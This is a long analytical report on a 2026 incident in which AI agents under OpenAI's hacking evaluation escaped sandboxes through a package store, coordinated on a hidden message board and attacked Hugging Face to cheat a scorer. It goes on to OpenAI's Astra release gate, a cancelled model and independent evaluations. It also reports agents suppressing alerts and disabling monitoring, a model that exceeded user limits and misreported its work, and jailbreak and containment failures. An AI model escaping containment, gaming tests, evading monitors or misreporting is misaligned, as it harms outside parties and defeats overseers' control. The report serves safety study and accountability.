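OpenAI ran the models in its evaluation without the classifiers that detect and block dangerous requests in its products. This gave the test copies more power to do harm than the live system, the reverse of ordinary staging. OpenAI left the classifiers out because a model that refuses a task reveals little about whether it could do it, and OpenAI needed to know this to decide which safeguards a released model would require.

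The agents also lacked the instructions and automatic reviews that restrain the models OpenAI's customers use, and some could reason for far longer than OpenAI's products allow. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model attacks systems outside its task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's system prompt and supporting software.

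As an invented example, suppose 1,200 agents each have a 0.1% chance of finding a way out. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999^1200, or about 70%. An average of 1.2 agents would escape if they are isolated from each other. If they share a message board, one agent's discovery can let out all 1,200. Making each agent's chance a hundred times lower would cut the chance of any escape to about 1.2%.

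OpenAI could have measured the models' full ability without removing every safeguard. A classifier that blocks hacking would ruin a hacking test, but a monitor that reads the agents' reasoning and alerts staff would not change the score. OpenAI's summary of the findings, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), acknowledges that the company already monitored many training runs and most internal use of coding agents in this way, but not these evaluations. Telling the models to attack only the assigned target might also have been compatible with the test, although it could have made them more cautious in general.

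Including unsolved tasks added to the danger. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from that group. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely as a solved one to come up there. The benchmark's creators had warned that some tasks might be impossible. OpenAI could have left out all 198, but it would have lost the hardest tasks, which are the most likely to reveal a new ability.

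The scoring gave agents little reason to give up. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, a Romanian article relaying Fortune's reporting, cites an analysis by the computer scientist Brad Knox and two co-authors. According to the analysis, an agent that admitted failure received the same failing grade as one caught cheating. If both outcomes score 0, cheating has a positive expected score whenever it has any chance of going undetected.

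METR and Redwood Research concluded that the agents targeted Hugging Face in order to cheat. They told Fortune that the agents had learned to produce the answers within hours of finding one another. In their view, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could make those answers look legitimately earned. Hugging Face said instead that the intruders wanted the answers themselves. According to OpenAI, its scorer never made the check that worried the agents, so the breach did not improve their scores.

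### The controls that were missing or weak

Many of OpenAI's research workloads used the same login to the package store. If each had had its own login, the store could have hidden one agent's files from the others, and investigators could more easily have traced each action to a single run. The agents also used the shared login to begin their takeover of the store in June. OpenAI removed it from new workloads in early July, but the agents found a way to leave messages without a login. Separate logins would probably have delayed the message board but not prevented it.

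OpenAI's layers of defence were also less independent than they seemed. The company blocked the agents from contacting the internet directly, but let them use a package store that could. On 9 July, its network controls blocked one agent's attempt to reach the internet, and the agent got out through the store instead. One weak service therefore broke the agents' isolation both from each other and from the outside world, much as a single tsunami disabled several power supplies at Fukushima. The monitoring was exposed too, since the 956 secrets included, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports, credentials for sensors in the company's own cybersecurity monitoring tool.

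The most important gap was the lack of a clear duty to stop. On 27 June, the on-call staff "advised" that the run could continue, and OpenAI's account does not identify who had the final decision. Authority to stop a run would not have been enough, because an engineer who expects to have to justify the lost results has good reason to let the run continue when the evidence is unclear. A rule that a run must stop unless someone can show that the alarm is false would put the burden of proof on the people who want to continue.

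The restart on 7 July needed a similar rule. Under change control, someone must approve returning a failed system to service, and that person needs to know what went wrong. OpenAI's approvers knew about the security flaw but apparently not about the message board. A second approver would have helped only if that person had spoken to the teams who saw the earlier warnings.

OpenAI's two accounts of 26 August differ on how serious this failure was. OpenAI wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the shorter summary it wrote that they "should have". By writing "should have", OpenAI admitted that the staff, or the rules they worked under, fell short.

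### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI grouped its measures under four headings.

| Heading | Main measures | Weakness they address |
|---|---|---|
| Security and containment | Virtual machines for risky code; two separate layers of network isolation; no internet access for high-risk work | The package store gave agents a way out |
| Monitoring | Automated checks of agents' reasoning and actions; urgent alerts at any hour; tools to halt evaluations | No monitor read the agents' reasoning in these evaluations |
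| Alignment | Training models to stop at broken tasks, distrust unauthorised instructions and stay within their permissions | Training had rewarded some cheating and probing |
| Incident response | Rules on when to escalate, which teams respond and who may pause, isolate or restore a system | Leaders did not know about the message board |

The clearest change to how activity is stopped is that OpenAI expects staff who receive one of the most severe alerts to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* describes this pause as automatic, but OpenAI's report leaves it to staff. The company was still building a system that would end an evaluation if nobody responded.

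If such a rule had covered the alert on 19 July, staff would have had to pause the runs by about 12:33, more than two hours before agents read the stored secrets. The rule might have been too slow on 11 July. Agents first extracted confidential data from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 UTC and posted working credentials for other agents 26 minutes later, at 05:04. OpenAI also allows up to 30 minutes for the alert to reach staff, so a pause could come an hour after the first sign. The rule works against agents this fast only if the alert comes early in the attack.

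OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This may be optimistic, because the company tuned its monitors during the investigation to recognise the kinds of behaviour that had occurred, and it doesn't say how much of that tuning the deployed system shares. It also gives no false alarm rate, and staff who receive many false alarms may start to dismiss alerts. On 27 June, people had the alert and decided to continue, so better detection alone would not have been enough.

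Agents may also interfere with monitoring. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that OpenAI disclosed in early October that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. This is a strong reason to put the monitor and the means of stopping a run on systems the agents cannot reach.

The plan is less specific about restarts. OpenAI promises to define who may approve a restart, but does not specify whether that person may belong to the team that wants the results. It did pause some training while it strengthened its controls, which suggests it now accepts delays it would probably have avoided in June.

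### Test breaches at other developers

Axios reports that in the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta said their models had also hacked real systems during testing before release. It did not mention a similar disclosure by Google, although OpenAI's spokesperson later said that every major AI lab had identified the problem. Financiarul, again relaying Fortune, counts the incident as one of more than 100 in which agents from leading laboratories escaped their limits and attacked outside organisations.

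These disclosures suggest that developers across the industry put increasingly capable models into test environments built for weaker models, with some safeguards removed. The disclosures do not show that other companies received similar warnings and continued regardless, as OpenAI did in June.

That distinction matters in the lawsuit that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed against OpenAI on 16 November 2026. His office calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models in a flawed environment, without proper oversight, though it knew they were dangerous, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a challenge common to the industry, and that the company had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. That reply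 addresses the flawed test environment better than the decision to let the run continue.

The complaint also alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had made only 27 public. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that the company reported the incidents itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. No court had ruled on the allegations when the state filed them.

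### Better isolation or better training

Wired reported that long-established isolation measures might have prevented the breach. Some of these measures were available at the time. The Stack explains that containers, a common way to separate programs, share the core of the machine's operating system, so a flaw in that core can let a program escape its container. A microVM, a small virtual machine, gives each test its own copy of the core. OpenAI did not require microVMs for all work in the affected research environment until 20 July.

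The agents' main route out was the package store, so stronger virtual machines would not have been enough. Copying the approved packages onto a server with no internet connection, an older and simpler remedy, would have closed that route, though researchers would have had to wait for staff to add new packages. OpenAI removed the store from the environment after the breach, which supports the view that the tests could have run with much less access.

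This view explains how the agents got out but not why so many of them tried. It also depends on builders finding every weakness before the agents do. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, but the agents still got through by combining unknown flaws. Isolation offers even less protection once a model is released, because customers want agents that can use the internet and work on real systems.

In *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argued in July that better infrastructure and safeguards would not be enough as models improved. He said developers would have to fix the training that produces such behaviour, and that they did not know how. He thinks OpenAI's response treats a deep problem with the models as a set of ordinary engineering faults.

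OpenAI's findings partly support him. In training runs that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly cheated and probed the systems around them, and sometimes received rewards for it. The model also trained while agents had the message board and unintended internet access. This could explain why wiping the board achieved so little. The agents had probably learned to look for such channels, and they soon made another.

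OpenAI has moved partway towards this view. *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says that the company first understood the breach mainly as a security issue and later recognised that the models had turned to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. But OpenAI's technical report called the incident an outlier, caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. Two of those conditions are not rare, since OpenAI trains its models to persist and admits that it struggles to keep broken tasks out of large training runs.

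Commentators disagree about whether the agents went rogue. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, told Scientific American that the agent had "not gone rogue" but had cheated at a task someone gave it. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* argues that describing the event as anything other than a misaligned AI going rogue misses the point. The disagreement is mostly about the word "rogue", and an agent that attacks another company to pass a test needs to be contained in either case.

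Mowshowitz's argument explains why the agents persisted, but it gives developers little guidance on what to do while nobody knows how to fix the training. He does not claim that isolation is useless, and developers have to rely on it for now. Neither his argument nor the case for better isolation explains why OpenAI's staff let the run continue after seeing what the agents were doing. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, a commentary on the incident, comes closer by arguing that whoever removes known safety measures is responsible for the result. In July, that responsibility could have meant keeping cyber evaluations closed until someone could explain how supposedly isolated agents had come to work together.

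## GPT-6 Astra: a capability threshold and a release in stages

On 7 August 2026, less than three weeks after linking the Hugging Face breach to its own agents, OpenAI announced that another of its models, Astra, might have reached the highest level of hacking ability defined in its safety rules. It later released the model as GPT-6 Astra. In July, staff had restarted a test that had run into trouble without having to show that they understood what had gone wrong. For Astra, OpenAI already had a capability gate, which it had written 16 months earlier.

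### How the gate works

The gate is part of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which covers only severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI takes a model through five steps.

1. OpenAI chooses which abilities to follow. Its three "tracked categories" are biological and chemical ability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. An ability qualifies only if it offers a plausible, measurable and new route to severe harm, and if that harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy.
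2. Each category has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model is High in cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general goal alone.
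3. Every covered model takes automated tests, for which OpenAI has set warning scores in advance. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, which can ask for a deeper study by experts.
4. A High model needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before OpenAI deploys it. A Critical model needs them during development too, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.
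5. The advisory group makes a recommendation, and the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, decides. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

The Safety Advisory Group has to assess a model whose abilities nobody specified, whereas an ordinary change approval covers a known change to a known system. Tests can show that the model has an ability but cannot rule one out, so OpenAI treats every result as a lower bound on what the model can do. To get closer to the model's full ability, it tests a version that rarely refuses, with the best tools available.

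The advisory group can conclude that a model is dangerous and still recommend its release if the group considers the safeguards good enough, whereas a change board that discovers a dangerous effect will usually reject the change. The release decision therefore depends as much on the group's judgement of the safeguards as on the capability threshold, and OpenAI has not set a numerical limit on the risk that may remain.

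### Astra at the gate

OpenAI reached its first conclusion about Astra on the evening of 6 August and published it the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The table shows what followed. Reinforcement learning is training by reward, the method that made GPT-4o flatter its users.

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's view of Astra | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
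| 7 August | Could not rule out Critical | Paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security requirements |
| 18 August | Might be Critical | Disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning and kept its largest planned run on hold |
| 28 August | No new finding | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Critical | Declared the safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Critical | Began a limited rollout |

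OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) presents the evidence for the Critical level. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known weaknesses into working attacks. Because it might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra took control far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary account.

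The threshold refers to "many" systems, and one browser and one operating system do not obviously qualify, so OpenAI could have argued that Astra fell below it. OpenAI chose the more cautious reading, and had already tightened its controls while it was unsure whether Astra met the threshold. This is some evidence that the gate works, because the decision delayed a valuable product.

OpenAI's written rule for a Critical model was stricter than what the company did. The rule required it to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security standards for that level. OpenAI also expected to update its Preparedness Framework before any model reached that level. The 2025 online post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticised the company for not having worked out its response to Critical capabilities. When Astra arrived 16 months later, the framework still listed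 security controls only for High models. On 18 August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite was in progress.

OpenAI stopped the Astra work that did not meet its new requirements and continued the rest. That is defensible if the requirements, which covered isolation, network access, protection of the weights and monitoring, amounted to the missing standard. But OpenAI wrote them while the model was on hold, and it restarted its largest run four days before it formally named the level. A standard written in 2025 would have been harder to fit to OpenAI's 2026 schedule.

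It is also hard to tell how much of the pause was due to the gate. *Path to Astra* says the two-week training pause came after the Hugging Face incident and was meant to harden research systems. The threshold's clearest additional effect was broader monitoring, described in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI already required monitoring of training and tests with tools for models as capable as Sol, and after 7 August it extended this to every use of Astra with tools. It estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. A developer that had not recently attacked another company might have been less willing to devote that much computing power to monitoring.

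### The evidence for the safeguards

OpenAI had to guard against people who misuse Astra and against harmful actions that Astra takes on its own. To test for misuse, it tried jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of these requests and Sol refused 59%, so the failure rate fell from 41% to 8.5%. An attacker can keep trying, however. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts would be

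1 − 0.915^20 ≈ 83%

Real attempts are not independent, and a request that gets past the model still has to get past OpenAI's classifiers and account monitoring. The safety of the release therefore depends heavily on these later layers, and *Path to Astra* gives no comparable figures for them.

To test for harmful actions by the model itself, OpenAI added decoy targets to the security systems surrounding the hardest ExploitGym tasks. Sol tried to reach the decoys in 56% of tests and Astra never did, but OpenAI did not say how many tests it ran. With 100 tests, Astra could have a true rate of up to about 3% and still make no attempts. The UK's AI Security Institute found the opposite ranking in a different simulation, with the standard safeguards off. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, Astra carried out forbidden attacks on software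 suppliers in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. Both results may be correct, since a model's behaviour can vary between settings, but they show how much an assessment of safeguards can depend on who designs the test.

### Opening a model one group at a time

OpenAI brought staged release to language models in 2019 with GPT-2, because it feared people would use the model's fluent text for spam and fake news. It published the smallest version in February, two larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November. Anyone could download each version, so the stages differed in model size rather than in who had access. Between stages, OpenAI and its research partners looked for misuse and studied how convincing readers found the text. By November, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then, two recent graduates had also trained a model of similar size, so there was less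 to gain from waiting.

When Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it restricted access by customer, giving the model to selected organisations so that they could fix weaknesses in important software before attackers had a comparable tool. This stage could show how much the model helped defenders, and it gave Anthropic time to develop safeguards for models of that strength. It also depended on keeping everyone else out, which was difficult, as the contractors who used a stolen key for about two weeks showed.

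OpenAI split Astra's release by function as well as by customer. It first gave a version that refuses advanced hacking requests to a limited set of organisations, and paying ChatGPT users were to get it next. It gave the strongest cyber functions to a small group of "alpha" testers and planned to extend them to more security professionals through its Daybreak Blue programme.

| Release | Who received what | What the stage could reveal | What would have stopped the next stage |
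|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Everyone, in successively larger versions | Misuse, and how convincing the text was | Strong evidence of misuse |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Selected organisations | Benefits to defenders, and the safeguards a wider release would need | A lack of adequate safeguards |
| Astra, general version | A limited set of organisations, then paying users | New jailbreaks, and false alarms that interrupt honest work | No stated limit |
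| Astra, strongest cyber functions | Alpha testers, then Daybreak Blue | Usefulness to defenders, and misuse by approved users | No stated limit |

Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might stop legitimate tasks, including long ones unrelated to security. If the monitor flags an action as possibly exceeding Astra's authority, a user in ChatGPT may have to review the action before it continues. This is a reasonable second check on the model, because the user did not choose the action, but it would not stop a malicious user, who would approve it.

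The last column of the table shows the main difference from a canary release, in which operators agree beforehand on the measures that will stop the rollout. When OpenAI announced Astra's stages, it did not say how many jailbreaks, misuse cases or interrupted tasks would make it stop. It could still stop, but it would have to decide with customers waiting and no agreed limit. The first stage may also be too reassuring, because OpenAI selects alpha testers it trusts, and their good behaviour is weak evidence of what strangers would do with the same functions.

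OpenAI can at least reverse a release stage, because Astra runs on its own servers. It can suspend an account, tighten a classifier or restore an earlier model. A developer that publishes a model's weights loses all three options because it cannot recall downloaded copies. Users can train away the model's refusals, and an improved version replaces the old one only for those who choose to switch. OpenAI's framework partly accounts for this. Releasing an existing model's weights can require a new assessment, in which testers should train the model further, as an attacker could.

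### The model that OpenAI held back

On 28 September, OpenAI cancelled the launch of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October 2026. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, relaying a Wall Street Journal report, the model was better at completing complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits that users set. It sometimes continued without asking permission or used outside tools when that could be unsafe. It was also less honest about what it had and had not done.

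These faults may have arisen partly because OpenAI had reduced what it calls "model laziness", the tendency to stop before a task is complete. An agent that is less likely to give up at an obstacle may also be less likely to stop when a rule blocks it. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described the balance as a trade-off and said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's behaviour. The threshold for hacking ability was not the reason, since OpenAI had already released one Critical model. After the GPT-4o update of April 2025, the company had promised to treat bad behaviour as a possible reason to block a launch, and it clearly kept that promise here.

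The cost was probably modest, however. thezvi points out in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, so OpenAI still had a new model to sell. It also hoped to train the same base model further and use it for later versions. Chief executive Sam Altman described the decision as a normal part of business, because the model would not have been good for users.

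A different model had caused a second training pause a week earlier. On 20 September, an agent in a training run that was supposed to be offline got through a gap in the network restrictions and queried a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule, the most severe alerts should lead to a pause much sooner than that, so either this alert was less severe or the rule did not work in practice. Detection had improved greatly since July, and most of the delay now came from stopping the run.

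OpenAI then suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. During the pause, it had teams of agents attack its research environment. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's settings that let them escape from sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the faults and resumed on 1 October.

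OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*, three weeks after training had resumed. METR and Redwood Research had separately found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but that they had not verified this.

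### One company on both sides of the gate

OpenAI sets the thresholds, runs most of the tests and decides whether the safeguards are sufficient. Its leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms and can reappoint them, so a member who objects too often might not be reappointed. Leadership can also decide without the group, which under the framework "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". Outside evaluation happens only if OpenAI considers it warranted and feasible.

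Under the same framework's ordinary change-control rule, several people should approve any change to critical infrastructure, but the chief executive or a delegate can alone approve the release of a model. Altering an important server is therefore subject to a stricter four-eyes rule than releasing a model that can break into one. The board can reverse a release decision, which partly makes up for this, but it does not have to approve a release beforehand.

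OpenAI can also relax its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the change will not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change. It must also remain more protective than the other developer. The conditions are sensible, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

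Coggins, Daniell and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, examined which actions the framework demands, encourages, allows or refuses. The conclusion in their title is a fair reading of the text, because leadership may accept any remaining risk. OpenAI still tightened its controls for Astra, so a rule that guarantees nothing can change what a company does, particularly when the rule is public and the company has just had an accident.

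Other developers have similar arrangements. In 2025, Google DeepMind's internal councils approved response plans when a model reached a warning threshold, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025). Twelve companies had published safety frameworks by then, and *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that new laws increasingly incorporate these frameworks into reporting requirements. Such requirements can make a company report whether it followed its own rules, but they do not strengthen weak rules.

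A company can also change the rules, as Anthropic did in February 2026 with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It had pledged to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful set the pace, and the careful ones lose the chance to do safety research on the most advanced models. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that Anthropic would not help anyone by stopping training.

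Chris Painter of METR, who had read a draft, took the change as a sign that methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with the models. He also warned that without fixed points at which a developer must stop, danger could grow gradually without ever causing alarm. Anthropic's argument is strong when a pause would leave development to less careful rivals. But the original pledge was valuable because it would have applied when stopping was hard, and stopping is hardest in a close race. The new condition also lets Anthropic judge the size of its own lead.

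Both companies have since sought rules that would also bind their rivals. By 1 December 2026, OpenAI was proposing common limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Each developer would have to prove that its safeguards were adequate before a model crossed an agreed level. If every serious competitor accepted these limits, they would address Anthropic's objection to pausing alone. Anthropic's chief executive had presented ideas for legislation on the pace of development hours before OpenAI published its proposal. Anthropic had also delayed the first phase of training for new advanced models by six weeks, for reasons it said were unrelated to any safety incident.

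OpenAI did not specify who would enforce the limits. It suggested basing them partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that the scores are hard to compare between laboratories and do not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. A limit shared between laboratories would also need a measurement that someone other than the developer can repeat. OpenAI has published its own scores, but they come from internal code and outsiders cannot check them.

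### Models at work before release

Developers use new models inside the company before releasing them, so a check at public release comes late. Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, described the danger in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025). Developers have good commercial reasons to use their best models for their own research, often with more access and fewer safeguards than customers get, and outsiders may not know the models exist. A misaligned model could then influence how its successors are built, or a few people could gain great power without anyone outside noticing. The paper recommended that companies extend their safety policies to internal use, restrict which staff may use which models, and set up a body to oversee them.

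The July breach confirmed part of this concern. A gate at public release would not have covered the research model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI never intended to release that model (OpenAI, 2026).

Internal use can also be a useful stage of testing. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a small number of employees used a model built for long tasks and ran into failures that its evaluations had missed. OpenAI withdrew access, wrote new tests based on those failures, added monitoring of whole tasks, and then restored limited access. But internal testing takes place on systems that hold the company's own code and credentials, so a serious failure there could do more damage than one in a customer's chat window.

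OpenAI's rules covered internal use unevenly. The Preparedness Framework applies to agents that OpenAI uses only internally if they substantially advance what AI can do. For models rated High in cybersecurity, it requires protection against misaligned behaviour before large-scale internal use. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which follows definitions in Californian and EU law, applies to internal models only "in some cases". For Astra, OpenAI added a mandatory test of the model's alignment before wider use by staff. Earlier work on a model still required no such test, including the kind of testing the July agents escaped from and the kind of training run the September agent escaped from.

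On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed moving the check earlier, by requiring developers to produce structured safety documents, ideally full safety cases, before they continue any major reinforcement learning run. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already applied the idea to developing models as well as deploying them.

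A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, who must show that a model is safe enough before it may proceed. Weak evidence should therefore hold the model back. A weak test has the opposite effect under a capability threshold, which lets a model proceed unless tests show that it is dangerous. Under a safety case, OpenAI would have had to explain on 7 July why agents that had twice escaped their isolation would not do so again before it resumed its cyber evaluations.

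The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists what the documents should cover. Developers should check training tasks for flaws that reward cheating, measure whether a model can tell it is being tested, and set limits on this beyond which the run may not continue. They should have models attack the sandboxes, keep agents' records where nobody can alter them, and be able to pause a run automatically before it does harm. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits they are harder to make rigorous for AI than for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour nobody predicted.

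For the same reason, one approval at the start of a run is not enough, as a model may gain new abilities during training. If OpenAI reviewed a run every ten days, a model that crossed a threshold just after one review could spend almost ten days under safeguards meant for a weaker model. More frequent reviews shorten that period but take more computing power and staff time. Monitoring has to protect the company between reviews, and on 20 September it triggered an alert long before anyone stopped the run.

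By 18 November, OpenAI had extended the idea beyond training. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages, in which a model moves from sandboxed research to employee use and then to public release, with a safety review before each move. The company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and monitors all internal use that involves tools. This closes much of the gap that Stix and colleagues identified. But the reviews remain internal, and OpenAI says only that its Safety Advisory Group and the board committee "may" examine the results.

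## Independent evaluation of AI developers

In OpenAI's safety reviews, the builder and the assessor work for the same company, under the same chief executive. Independent evaluation is meant to separate the two roles. How well it does so depends on who chooses the assessor, who pays them, and who can end the arrangement, because these factors determine whether the assessor can safely report unfavorable findings.

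### Degrees of separation

The smallest degree of separation is to have a second team in the same company evaluate the model. That team knows the systems well and gets access easily, but its pay and promotion depend on managers who want the model released. Most published testing is of this kind. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and finds that 68% were internal. Outsiders did the other 166 or so. The same few outside organisations appear across developers, and some receive money from developers they help to evaluate.

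*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) uses "internal audit" in its corporate sense, for a team that checks whether a company's risk management, controls and governance work. The team is independent of senior management and reports directly to the board. Many listed companies, especially in finance, divide the work into three "lines". The people who make the product are responsible for its risks, specialists such as compliance staff support and challenge them, and internal audit tells the board whether the first two lines are doing their jobs.

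OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group seems to belong to the second line, since it advises the managers who decide. An internal auditor would check whether the group saw all the results for Astra and whether the safeguards it relied on were really in place, without repeating the group's tests. She would report her findings to the board. Whistleblowers could also approach her. In June 2026, OpenAI staff knew about the agents' message board while the leaders handling the response did not. Internal auditors look for this kind of gap, though a periodic audit could easily have missed it. Schuett concedes that internal audit adds friction, that senior management can capture it, and that its value depends on whether individual auditors recognise bad practice.

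An outside evaluator to whom a developer gives access has a separate employer and its own reputation to protect. OpenAI has supported external tests on early versions of its models since GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. But researchers disagree about whether an organisation that tests a model under contract is external. Schuett notes that the contract would make METR an internal auditor under one definition, and that METR regards itself as a research organisation, not an auditor.

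A law that requires an audit creates the most separation between developer and evaluator because the developer can no longer refuse one, though it may still be free to pick the auditor.

Even a legal auditor may have no authority to stop a release. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) propose a supervisor who could stop a system. They would distrust any claim to this authority unless someone had used it or tested it under independent observation.

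### METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI

The inquiry into the Hugging Face breach is the best-documented case of an outside evaluator working by invitation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR went to OpenAI's premises with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was under contract to METR. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit, from the evening of 29 July to the evening of 31 July, but then invited them back for 5–6 August and 15–16 August, making six days in all.

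The extra visits changed the findings. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, the records of an agent's actions and reasoning, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Transcripts chosen this way show the attack well but can leave out agents that used the message board for other purposes. The investigators pointed this out in a draft, and for the third visit OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the board for any purpose. Excluding duplicates, the total was about 1,300. The investigators had thought that "PHASEONE", which appeared repeatedly in the messages, was a stage in one of the agents' projects. On the third visit they learned that it was the name of an agent, and usually meant one that had organised much of the work.

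They also checked whether OpenAI had given them everything. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their sample accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board, although many transcripts had small gaps. The check required trusting OpenAI only about the copy of the board, which OpenAI had supplied.

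The investigators could not query the research model, which accounted for about 95% of the attacking agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it and said that its own researchers could not use it either. They also could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for data. They did speak to nine researchers in some depth.

OpenAI also chose the period to be examined, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data came from 7 July or later. The investigation therefore did not cover the message boards that agents had used in training since May, or the takeover of a research cluster on 19 July. The parties agreed on seven questions. Six resembled ones that METR had already proposed for such inquiries, and OpenAI added the seventh, which was whether the benchmark had contributed to the agents' behaviour. That question was fair, and the answer was yes, but it was also the one most likely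 to shift some of the blame elsewhere.

The agreement excluded how training had produced the behaviour, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, and whether OpenAI's safeguards, investigation and remedies were adequate. The inquiry therefore covered what the agents did but hardly examined the company's conduct. On-call staff let the run continue on 27 June, within the agreed period, but none of the seven questions was about their reasons.

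OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except a general description of the terms. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, where the private version had over 100, and METR paraphrased the rest. It also withheld some figures and some context about how it had trained the research model. METR stated at the top of the report that, apart from the cuts METR marked, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions. This practice is useful because readers can see roughly where information is missing, though not what changed in response to OpenAI's comments on the draft's emphasis and tone.

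### A suspect as research assistant

METR took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. It could hardly have reviewed the transcripts without them. Three people working for six days would each have had to read about 72 transcripts a day, and many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (word fragments). A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which would take a fast reader 50 hours.

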